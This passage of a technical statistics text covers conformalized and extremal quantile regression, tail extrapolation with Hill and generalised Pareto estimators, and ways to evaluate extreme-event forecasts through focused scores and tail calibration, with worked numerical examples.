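Computing leave-one-out coverage would normally take n separate fits, but one fit is enough here because the sign of each observation's pull shows whether that observation would be covered if left out.

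The level adjustment worked in simulations up to d/n = 0.1, but with many more predictors, even a level close to 1 gave too little coverage. This is probably because the adjusted level given by the formula reaches 1 at d/n = 0.2. Adding a constant failed for d/n of 0.3 or more, even with the largest constant allowed. Gibbs and colleagues therefore combine both methods with a ridge penalty, which shrinks the slopes towards zero. They pick the penalty that makes misses least correlated with the predictors, from the several that can give the right coverage.

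The threshold method replaces the same researchers' earlier method, which drew the threshold at random. Random thresholds give exactly the right coverage on average, but in a simulation with 200 observations and 40 predictors, the average forecast changed by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw, and the miss rate ranged from half to twice the target. A fixed threshold removes this variation, though the method still needs extra computation for every new case.

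All three corrections gave accurate coverage in simulations with 200 observations. Gibbs and colleagues then built 90% intervals for crime rates, training on 400 communities, and for the number of times people shared news articles, training on 200 articles. As the number of predictors grew, intervals from plain quantile regression missed the true value far too often, while the corrected methods kept coverage close to 90%. The threshold method gave wider intervals than adjusting the level or adding a constant, but its misses were less correlated with the predictors, so it suits an analyst who cares about coverage within subgroups.

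### Conformalized quantile regression

The best-known correction works with any model, including the neural networks that did so badly in the table. It comes from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, and it applies the rank argument for sample quantiles to a model's errors on held-out data. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Split the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of m cases.
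2. Fit the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles on the training set, by any method.
3. Give each calibration case a score. If the outcome is outside its fitted interval, the score is the distance to the nearer end. If it is inside, the score is minus that distance.
4. Sort the scores and take the one with rank 0.9(m + 1), rounded up. Call it Q.
5. For each new case, lower the bottom of the fitted interval by Q and raise the top by Q.

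Suppose a fitted interval is 60 to 170. An outcome of 180 has a score of 10, and an outcome of 100 has a score of −40. If Q is 6, the interval becomes 54 to 176. If the fitted intervals were too wide, so that Q is −5, it becomes 65 to 165.

A new outcome lies inside its adjusted interval exactly when its score is at most Q. If the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 scores. The coverage is therefore at least 90%, and without ties it is at most 90% plus 1/(m + 1), even if the model is poor. With 50 calibration cases, Q is the 46th smallest score and the coverage is 46/51, or 90.2%.

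Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, with 20 random splits of each. They divided the outcomes by their average absolute value, so that interval lengths are comparable:

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile neural network | 88.5% | 1.49 |
| Quantile neural network, conformalized | 90.1% | 1.40 |
| Quantile random forest | 92.6% | 2.23 |
| Quantile random forest, conformalized | 90.3% | 1.41 |
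| Neural network for the mean, with a fixed-width conformal interval | 89.9% | 2.16 |

The conformalized intervals were shorter than the originals even though the original models trained on all the data. Romano and colleagues suggest that this is because calibration can shrink intervals that are too wide and lets an analyst tune the levels of the underlying model without losing the guarantee. In *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019), Romano and colleagues' method typically gave shorter intervals than a similar one from the same year. Sesia and Candès also prove that, under additional assumptions, both methods are efficient in large samples.

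Holding data back can lengthen prediction intervals when data are scarce. In Gibbs and colleagues' two real datasets, conformalized quantile regression had the right coverage, but its intervals were longer than those from adjusting the level or adding a constant, which use all the data for fitting.

The guarantee covers less than people sometimes assume:

- **It is an average over cases.** Calibration moves every interval by the same amount, so it can't repair a model that is wrong in different ways for different cases. It would leave the earlier single forecast of 8 for the narrow and wide groups almost unchanged, because the overall coverage is already 90%. Isaev and colleagues note that without further assumptions no useful method can guarantee coverage at every x.
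- **It is an average over calibration sets.** With 99 calibration cases, the actual coverage of the finished intervals varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 it is about 1 point.
- **It applies to the whole interval.** The misses may all be at one end. Calibrating each end separately fixes this, but it increased the average length from 1.40 to 1.58 for the neural networks.
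- **It assumes that the mix of cases stays the same.** If it changes in a known way, reweighting the calibration cases restores the guarantee, but the effective number of cases falls. When the share of the wide group rises from 50% to 90%, Isaev and colleagues' formula makes 1,000 calibration cases worth about 610.

Isaev and colleagues also bound the error in coverage at individual predictor values, averaged across x, once the data are fixed. One part of the bound grows with the error in the fitted quantiles, and the other shrinks as the calibration set grows. Good coverage for each kind of case therefore still depends on fitting the quantiles well. If the fitted quantiles were exact, 1,000 calibration cases would keep the average error below about 4.8 percentage points with 95% probability.

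### Smoothing the loss and training on many levels

Minimising the pinball loss recovers the right quantile as the sample grows, but it doesn't use a finite sample as efficiently as possible. The sample quantile depends on one or two order statistics, not on how far away the neighbouring observations are. Also using the neighbours reduces the variance but adds a small bias.

One way to do this is to round off the corner of the loss. In *Fast calibrated additive quantile regression* (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2017), the loss for an error u = y − t becomes, apart from a scale factor,

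(τ − 1)u + h log(1 + e^(u/h)),

where h sets the width of the rounded part. As h shrinks to zero, this becomes the pinball loss. Its population minimiser is the τ-quantile of the outcome plus random noise from a logistic distribution with scale h, so it is slightly further out than the true quantile when the density is falling away from the centre.

Fasiolo and colleagues show that for small h the reduction in variance is proportional to h, while the squared bias is proportional to h⁴. A little smoothing therefore always helps in large samples. If the noise doesn't depend on the predictors, the best width is

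h = (9 d f(q) / (n π⁴ f′(q)²))^(1/3),

where d here counts all the coefficients and f′(q) is the slope of the density at the quantile. For the 0.9 quantile of 100 standard normal draws, h is about 0.15. The leading terms of their formula then put the mean squared error about a fifth below that of the sample quantile, which is like having a quarter more data. With 10,000 draws, h is about 0.03 and the gain is about 5%.

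The best smoothing width depends on the density and its slope, which the analyst has to estimate. Fasiolo and colleagues first fit a model of the average and the spread, then use the standardised errors to estimate the density and its slope. Their work began with forecasting electricity demand for the French producer EDF, a task in which speed also mattered. The smooth loss has a continuous slope, so they could use fast fitting methods that the corner of the pinball loss rules out.

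Another way to use more of the data is to train a single model on every quantile level at once. *Expected Pinball Loss for Quantile Regression and Inverse CDF Estimation* (Narayan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves that minimising the average pinball loss over all levels can estimate a single quantile more efficiently than minimising the loss for that quantile alone. In experiments on simulated and real data, the averaged loss was likely to estimate a specific target quantile as well as or better than the single-quantile loss.

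The gain comes from what the model assumes about how the quantiles at different levels are related. In an extreme case, the analyst knows that the outcome is normal. The 0.9 quantile is then the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations, and every observation helps to estimate both. With 100 draws, this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.135, compared with 0.171 for the sample quantile. But if the true distribution has a different shape, the estimate generally converges to the wrong value, while the sample quantile still converges to the right one.

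## Tail quantiles: estimation and checking with few observations

A sample quantile depends on the observations close to the true quantile, and there may be none far out in the tail. If F has no jumps, each observation has a 1% chance of exceeding the true 0.99 quantile, so a sample of 100 has no observations above it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. It takes 299 observations to have a 95% chance of getting at least one above it.

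The tail count, n(1 − τ), is the number of observations expected beyond the quantile. It is 1 for 100 observations at level 0.99 and for 1,000 observations at level 0.999, and in both cases the chance that no observation falls beyond the quantile is about 37%. For a tail count of k, that chance is about e^(−k), so a 95% chance of at least one observation beyond the quantile requires a tail count of about 3.

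Minimising the pinball loss returns an estimate even when the sample is too small for the requested level. With 100 observations, the sample minimiser is the largest observation at levels 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9999. Its expected coverage is 100/101, about 0.99, in all three cases.

Even with observations beyond the quantile, the estimate is imprecise. For standard normal outcomes, the variance formula for sample quantiles gives:

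| Level τ | Standard error × √n | Observations for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 1.71 | 290 |
| 0.99 | 3.73 | 1,400 |
| 0.999 | 9.39 | 8,800 |

If an outcome has heavier tails than the normal distribution and exceeds y with probability y^(−1/γ), where γ is the tail index, the same formula gives a standard error of about γ/√(tail count) times the quantile. With γ = 0.5 and a tail count of 25, the standard error is about 10% of the quantile, whether the sample has 2,500 observations at level 0.99 or 25,000 at level 0.999.

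### Three regimes

The variance formula comes from a limit in which n grows while the level stays fixed. The tail count then grows without bound, so the limit may be a poor guide to a sample with a tail count of 2. Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal Quantile Regression*, also let the level move with the sample size, as the classical theory of ordered observations does. Chernozhukov works with low quantiles. The upper quantiles of Y are minus the lower quantiles of −Y, so the results carry over with 1 − τ in place of τ. There are three regimes:

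- **Central.** The level stays fixed as n grows.
- **Intermediate.** The level approaches 1, but slowly enough that the tail count still grows without limit. For example, τ = 1 − 1/√n has a tail count of √n.
- **Extreme.** The level approaches 1 so fast that the tail count settles at a finite number k. For example, τ = 1 − 5/n always has a tail count of 5.

In large samples, sample quantiles are approximately normal in the first two regimes but not in the third, because the number of observations above the true quantile is roughly normal only when the tail count is large. When the tail count is 1, that number is 0 about 37% of the time, 1 about 37% of the time and 2 or more otherwise, however large n is. The normal approximation also treats the density as constant between the estimate and the true quantile, but in the far tail the density can fall severalfold over that distance.

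For a power-law tail, the limit in the extreme regime has a simple form. The share of the population beyond the k-th largest of n observations is about Γ_k/n, where Γ_k is the sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. The quantile with tail count k has a share k/n beyond it. Converting shares into values gives

(k-th largest observation)/(true quantile) ≈ (Γ_k/k)^(−γ).

The k-th largest observation is the upper end of the set of sample minimisers when k is a whole number. With γ = 1, the ratio falls in the following ranges nine times out of ten:

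| Tail count | Extreme-value limit | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 to 19.5 | −0.64 to 2.64 |
| 5 | 0.55 to 2.54 | 0.26 to 1.74 |
| 30 | 0.76 to 1.39 | 0.70 to 1.30 |

The limiting distribution is skewed, so overestimates can be far larger than underestimates. At a tail count of 1, the normal approximation even gives negative ratios some probability.

The survey *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2017) uses a simulation to compare the extreme-value and normal approximations to the distribution of a sample quantile. The simulation drew 10,000 samples of 200 observations from a Cauchy distribution (γ = 1). Restated for the upper tail, the levels were 0.975, 0.8 and 0.7, with tail counts of 5, 40 and 60. At tail counts of 5 and 40, the extreme-value approximation was very close to the true distribution and much closer than the normal one. The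 two became comparable only at 60. At the 0.975 level, the true quantile is 12.7, and nine estimates in ten fall between about 7 and 32.

Their rule of thumb is to use extreme-value methods when the tail count is below 30. The Cauchy result at 40 suggests that 30 can be too low for very heavy tails.

In regression, the rule applies to the tail count divided by the number of coefficients. If the predictors are indicators that split the sample into equal groups, each coefficient is the sample quantile of its own group, so the tail count is divided equally among the groups. For continuous predictors, a tail count of 15 to 20 per coefficient was enough in the survey's experiments. Rare indicators need more care: with 10,000 observations at level 0.99, the tail count is 100, but the coefficient of an indicator that applies to 2% of cases behaves like a quantile with a tail count of 2. Chernozhukov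 and colleagues advise computing both kinds of interval and treating a large gap between them as a warning.

### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Analysts often use the bootstrap instead of a formula to estimate standard errors. It draws new samples of size n from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the estimate for each one. It doesn't work for extreme quantiles, even in large samples. For example, the largest value in a resample never exceeds the largest value in the data, and equals it whenever the resample contains that observation, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. In new samples from the population, the largest value varies smoothly and is often higher than the one in the data.

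Chernozhukov and colleagues describe two alternatives. The extremal bootstrap estimates the tail index and simulates samples from a standard distribution with that index. Extremal subsampling draws smaller samples without replacement and estimates in each the quantile with the same tail count as the original. With 1,738 observations at level 0.99, the tail count is 17.4. A subsample of 91 has the same tail count at level 0.81, and the full sample estimates the 0.81 quantile well enough to measure the subsample errors against it.

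Both methods divide each error by the gap between two sample quantiles, because the scale of the errors can't otherwise be estimated reliably from the data. Subsampling doesn't require an estimate of the tail index, and the survey recommends it for regression. The bootstrap can be more accurate if its stronger assumptions hold.

The survey applies subsampling to the daily returns of Citigroup shares from 2009 to 2015, using a model with seven coefficients based on the previous day's returns of Citigroup and two share indices. Near the middle of the distribution, the normal and subsampling intervals almost coincided. For losses beyond the 0.95 quantile, the normal intervals were often narrower, so they probably understated the uncertainty. This is consistent with the rule of thumb, since there are only about 12 tail observations per coefficient at level 0.95.

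### Extrapolating from a moderate quantile

None of this helps an analyst who needs a quantile beyond all the data. The standard approach is to estimate a less extreme quantile, at a level τ₀ with plenty of observations beyond it, and extrapolate. For a power-law tail, Yoshida (2019), in *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions*, uses a formula that Weissman published in 1978:

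q(τ) ≈ q(τ₀) × ((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ.

Hill's estimator is the usual way to estimate the tail index γ from the data. It divides each observation above the threshold q(τ₀) by the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Its standard error is about γ/√k, where k is the number of observations above the threshold.

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 daily losses, 50 of them above 3%, and the average logarithm is 0.3. The estimated 0.999 quantile is then

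3% × (0.05/0.001)^0.3 = 3% × 50^0.3 = 9.7%.

The standard error of the tail index is 0.3/√50 = 0.042. Extrapolation multiplies it by log 50, about 3.9, so the estimated quantile has a relative standard error of about 17%, nearly all of it from the error in the index. The direct estimate, the largest of the 1,000 losses, would lie between 0.72 and 2.4 times the true quantile with 90% probability. Extrapolating further, to the 0.9999 quantile, is less precise and gives an estimate of 19% with a relative standard error of about 27%.

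The gain in precision comes from an assumption that the data can't fully check, which is that the same power law continues beyond the threshold. Suppose the outcome is really standard normal and the threshold is its 0.95 quantile, 1.645. Hill's estimate then converges to 0.21, although a normal tail falls faster than any power law:

| Level | True quantile | Power law | Generalised Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
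| 0.999 | 3.09 | 3.77 | 3.09 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 6.14 | 3.65 |

The last column uses a more flexible tail model, the generalised Pareto distribution. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give its quantile formula as

q(τ) ≈ u + (σ/γ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^γ − 1],

where u is the threshold, the quantile at τ₀, and σ is a scale. If σ = γu, this is Weissman's formula. A γ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative γ gives a tail with an upper limit. Like the normal distribution in the central limit theorem, this model is what most common distributions approach, in this case as the threshold rises.

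The table uses the σ and γ that match the mean and variance of the normal outcomes above the threshold. The fitted quantile is very close at 0.999 and slightly low at 0.9999. Under the fitted model no outcome exceeds 5.2, although about one in ten million normal outcomes does, so even a good tail model is reliable only for a limited distance beyond the data.

A lower threshold leaves more observations for estimating the tail but includes data that may not follow the tail model. For Citigroup's losses, the bias-corrected estimates of γ were fairly stable, at 0.31, 0.35 and 0.29 for thresholds at levels 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. But the 90% interval at 0.95 ran from 0.25 to 0.46, which gives a factor of between 2.7 and 6.1 for extrapolating from the 0.95 to the 0.999 quantile.

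In regression, the survey extrapolates each coefficient in a similar way. For a day after all three share prices stayed flat, the direct fit put Citigroup's 0.995 loss quantile at 6.6%, and extrapolation from level 0.95 put it at 6.7%. Extrapolation also gave 12.2% at 0.999 and 27.4% at 0.9999, where the researchers could not calculate a direct fit. But a fall of 1 percentage point in the shares the day before added 2.2 points to the 0.995 loss quantile in the direct fit and 4.8 points in the extrapolated one. The data don't settle which is right, because only about nine observations lie beyond the direct fit and the tail model used for extrapolation can't be verified.

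### Flexible models in the tail

Machine-learning models make few assumptions about how the data arise, so they interpolate well but behave arbitrarily where there are no data, as Engelke and colleagues point out. They cite studies in which AI weather models did worse than physical models at forecasting record-breaking events, which by definition exceed everything in the training data.

Extreme quantile regression combines the two approaches. A typical method first uses a flexible model to estimate a moderate conditional quantile given x, such as the 0.9 or 0.95 quantile. It then fits a generalised Pareto tail to the observations above that quantile, often letting the scale and tail index depend on x, and extrapolates to the extreme quantile. Researchers have built versions with gradient boosting, random forests and neural networks. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression*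 (2025) uses a forest to estimate quantiles beyond the range of the sample, and describes methods of this kind as competitive when the quantile is extreme and there are many predictors.

Yoshida simulated samples of 200 to 1,000 observations with a heavy-tailed outcome and one predictor. A smooth curve fitted directly with the pinball loss was accurate at levels from 0.8 to 0.9, but clearly wrong from 0.95 upwards, and the error grew much larger as the level rose. Extrapolated curves did better. When the true tail index was the same at every x, a single pooled estimate did better than separate estimates because it varied less. When the true index changed with x, separate estimates were slightly better. Yoshida also notes that researchers disagree about where direct estimation should stop. One rule puts the limit at a tail count of 30 and another at 3, and 3 worked well in samples of up to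 1,000.

Theory lags behind these methods. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) studies neural networks that estimate tail averages and quantiles at fixed levels. It says that its framework doesn't extend directly to levels that approach the end of the distribution, and it leaves deep quantile regression at those levels, along with the theory for it, to future research.

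Predictors can be extreme too, as when a river forecaster sees upstream flows higher than any on record. Leroux and colleagues prove error bounds for this case. They assume that, as the predictors grow, the distribution of the outcome approaches one that depends only on their direction, meaning their sizes relative to each other. Their method therefore trains on the cases with the largest predictors and uses only the direction. An outcome that keeps growing in proportion to its predictors violates the assumption unless the analyst rescales it first. They tested the method on flow data from the Danube.

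### Conformal bounds at extreme levels

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage without a tail model, but it needs enough data. For an upper bound at level τ with m calibration cases, the method takes the score with rank (m + 1)τ, rounded up. If that rank is greater than m, there is no such score and the bound is infinite. A finite bound therefore requires

m ≥ τ/(1 − τ),

which is 9 cases at level 0.9, 99 at 0.99 and 999 at 0.999. With 998 cases at 0.999, the rank is 998.001, which rounds up to 999, one more than the number of scores.

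With exactly 999 cases, the bound comes from the largest score, and its coverage is 0.999 only on average. The chance that any one bound misses more than 0.2% of cases, twice the target rate, is 0.998^999, or about 14%.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, get a finite bound from fewer cases by fitting a generalised Pareto tail to the calibration scores and extrapolating. An extrapolated quantile can be too low, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for it. For a target miss rate of 0.1%, they can estimate the 0.9995 quantile of the scores and take the upper end of a 99.95% interval. With probability at least 0.9995, this upper end is above the true quantile and so covers at least 99.95% of new scores. The overall coverage is therefore at least 0.9995 × 0.9995, just over 0.999.

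The guarantee now depends on the confidence interval being right, which in turn depends on the tail model. Pasche and colleagues tested the method on one-day-ahead forecasts of river flow. The standard conformal method gave bounds that were either infinite or covered too little, and the new method improved coverage. A flood planner who needs the 0.999 quantile and has 300 calibration cases has to assume something about the tail, and this method at least allows for uncertainty in the fitted tail.

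### Comparing two tail forecasts

Checking a tail forecast takes a lot of data too. Suppose the outcome is standard normal and two forecasters give its 0.99 quantile as 2.0 and 2.326. The second is right. The first is exceeded by 2.3% of outcomes instead of 1%, which would be a serious error for a flood defence or a bank's reserves. The difference between their pinball losses on one outcome is:

| Outcome | Probability | Loss of 2.0 minus loss of 2.326 |
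|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 97.7% | −0.003 |
| 2.0 to 2.326 | 1.3% | rises from −0.003 to 0.323 |
| Above 2.326 | 1.0% | 0.323 |

The wrong forecast has the lower loss on almost 98% of outcomes, because it is closer to them. The right one wins on average because of the rare outcomes above 2. By the integral formula for excess loss, the average difference is

∫ from 2.0 to 2.326 of (0.99 − F(s)) ds = 0.00184.

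The standard deviation of the difference is 0.0376, about 20 times the average. Over n cases the average difference has a standard error of 0.0376/√n, so the expected difference is two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.0376/0.00184)² ≈ 1,700.

Even then, half of all such comparisons would show a difference of less than two standard errors. The expected difference reaches three standard errors at about 3,800 cases. For an error of 0.326 in a forecast of the median, it reaches two standard errors at about 220 cases.

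Counting exceedances needs fewer cases here. The gap between exceedance rates of 2.3% and 1% reaches two standard errors with about 550 cases. But a count checks only average coverage.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on extreme cases makes honest forecasters look bad, even though ordinary cases contribute little information about the tail. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy.

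They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part μ that forecasters can know, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part with variance 2/3. A perfect forecaster reports μ, an "unconditional" one always reports 0, and an "extremist" reports μ + 2.5. The table gives their mean absolute errors:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.80 | 2.04 |
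| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores better on the largest 5% of outcomes because selecting them also selects cases where the unpredictable part was large. These outcomes average about 2.1, but μ averages only 0.7 in these cases because it accounts for a third of the variance. The perfect forecaster is therefore about 1.4 too low, even though nobody could have done better in advance, while the extremist is about 1.1 too high.

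The same selection changes which quantile the pinball loss recovers. If the outcome is standard normal and only outcomes in the top 5% are scored, the best report at level 0.99 is the 0.99 quantile of those outcomes. A share of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the whole population lies above it, so it is the population's 0.9995 quantile, 3.29, instead of its 0.99 quantile, 2.33.

Judging forecasts this way can have legal consequences. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people, prosecutors tried six scientists and a government official for not warning the public, and an Italian court convicted them of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 and upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

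Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, because honest forecasts stay unbiased within each group. This works for forecasts that already exist, but it is less safe when forecasters know the rule in advance. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, gives the example of a weather agency comparing two systems for forecasting heavy rain. If the agency scores only hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, a system's developers can have it forecast exactly 20 mm to bring an hour into the comparison when they expect to win. If only the first system's forecasts decide which hours count, its developers can cap them at 19.9 mm and avoid any comparison.

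### Scores that focus on the tail

Taggart's solution is to score every case but count only part of the loss. The pinball loss is a sum of simple pieces, one for each threshold θ, as in a Murphy diagram. Each piece is consistent for the quantile, so the sum of the pieces with thresholds above some value a is too. This partial loss is the ordinary pinball loss with the forecast t replaced by max(t, a) and the outcome y by max(y, a). Using min instead of max gives the loss from the thresholds below a, and the two parts add up to the full loss.

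At τ = 0.9 with a = 20, for example:

| Forecast | Outcome | Full loss | Part below 20 | Part above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the outcome was ordinary, but the high forecast still adds 0.5 to the upper part, so this score doesn't reward always forecasting high values. Scoring only extreme outcomes would have left that case out.

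The upper part alone is consistent but not strictly consistent. If the true quantile is below 20, every forecast up to 20 has the same expected score. Taggart notes that a small positive weight at low thresholds restores strict consistency. The weight can also rise gradually. For daily rainfall in Sydney, it rose from 0 at 35.8 mm, which rainfall exceeds about 12 times a year, to 1 at 42.2 mm, which it exceeds about six times a year. With this weight, one of two forecasting systems at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology scored better than the other for the 0.9 quantile at one and two days ahead, but worse for the 0.25 quantile at one day ahead.

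Splitting a loss into parts can reveal differences that don't show in the total. Taggart simulated 10,000 cases for two systems that forecast the mean, and split the squared error at 10. The totals, 4.14 and 4.02, were statistically indistinguishable, but the first system scored 0.61 below 10 and 3.53 above it, while the second scored 2.65 and 1.36. A user could sensibly take the first system's forecast when both forecasts are below 10 and the second's when both are above.

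However, a focused score doesn't always reduce the number of cases a comparison needs. The forecasts 2.0 and 2.326 differ only at thresholds between those numbers. Dropping the thresholds below 2 leaves the difference between their scores unchanged on every outcome, so comparing them still takes 1,700 cases. The focused score helps when the forecasts also differ at low thresholds, because it removes noise from decisions the user doesn't care about.

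### Tail calibration

Some users need the whole tail of a forecast distribution, to estimate how bad an extreme event could be as well as how likely it is. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that no score can reliably detect a wrong tail. Allen, Koh and colleagues prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2025) that using several scores at once doesn't help. They propose two checks on the forecasts above a high threshold t.

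The occurrence ratio for a threshold t is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of more than 10 mm of rain on each of 1,000 days, the sum is 20. If 30 of those days exceed 10 mm, the ratio is 1.5, and the forecast probabilities of heavy rain were too low.

**Severity.** For each outcome y above t, calculate

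(F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)),

where F is the forecast distribution. This is the probability, according to the forecast, that an outcome known to exceed t would be at or below y. If the forecast puts a 2% chance on more than 10 mm and 0.4% on more than 25 mm, an outcome of 25 mm gives (0.996 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.8. With correct forecasts, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 1 mean that extreme events are worse than the forecasts suggest.

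A forecast is tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the severity values approach an even spread as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. Both conditions are needed. For example, a forecast that doubles every exceedance probability above some point can pass the severity check, because the factor of 2 cancels, but its occurrence ratio is 0.5.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, 81,548 cases in all. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of the weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. One statistical correction used these runs to set the parameters of a logistic distribution, and another did the same for a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

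Both corrections made the forecasts much better calibrated overall. Above 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light, while the extreme-value forecasts were close to calibrated. But the logistic forecasts had a continuous ranked probability score about 1% better, so choosing between the two by that score would have meant using the forecasts that were unreliable for heavy rain.

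Formal tests gave less clear results for the extreme-value forecasts. The forecasts' severity values passed at 15 mm (p = 0.83) but not at 5 or 10 mm, and the occurrence ratio was borderline at 15 mm (p = 0.04). The tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often get heavy rain on the same day, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence against the forecasts. The choice of threshold t is a compromise, because a higher threshold is closer to the tail but leaves fewer outcomes. Only about 400 of the 81,548 outcomes were above 15 mm.

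Like ordinary calibration, tail calibration doesn't measure how informative a forecast is. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, such as days with similar weather. That would expose a forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every day, but each group would have even fewer extreme outcomes.
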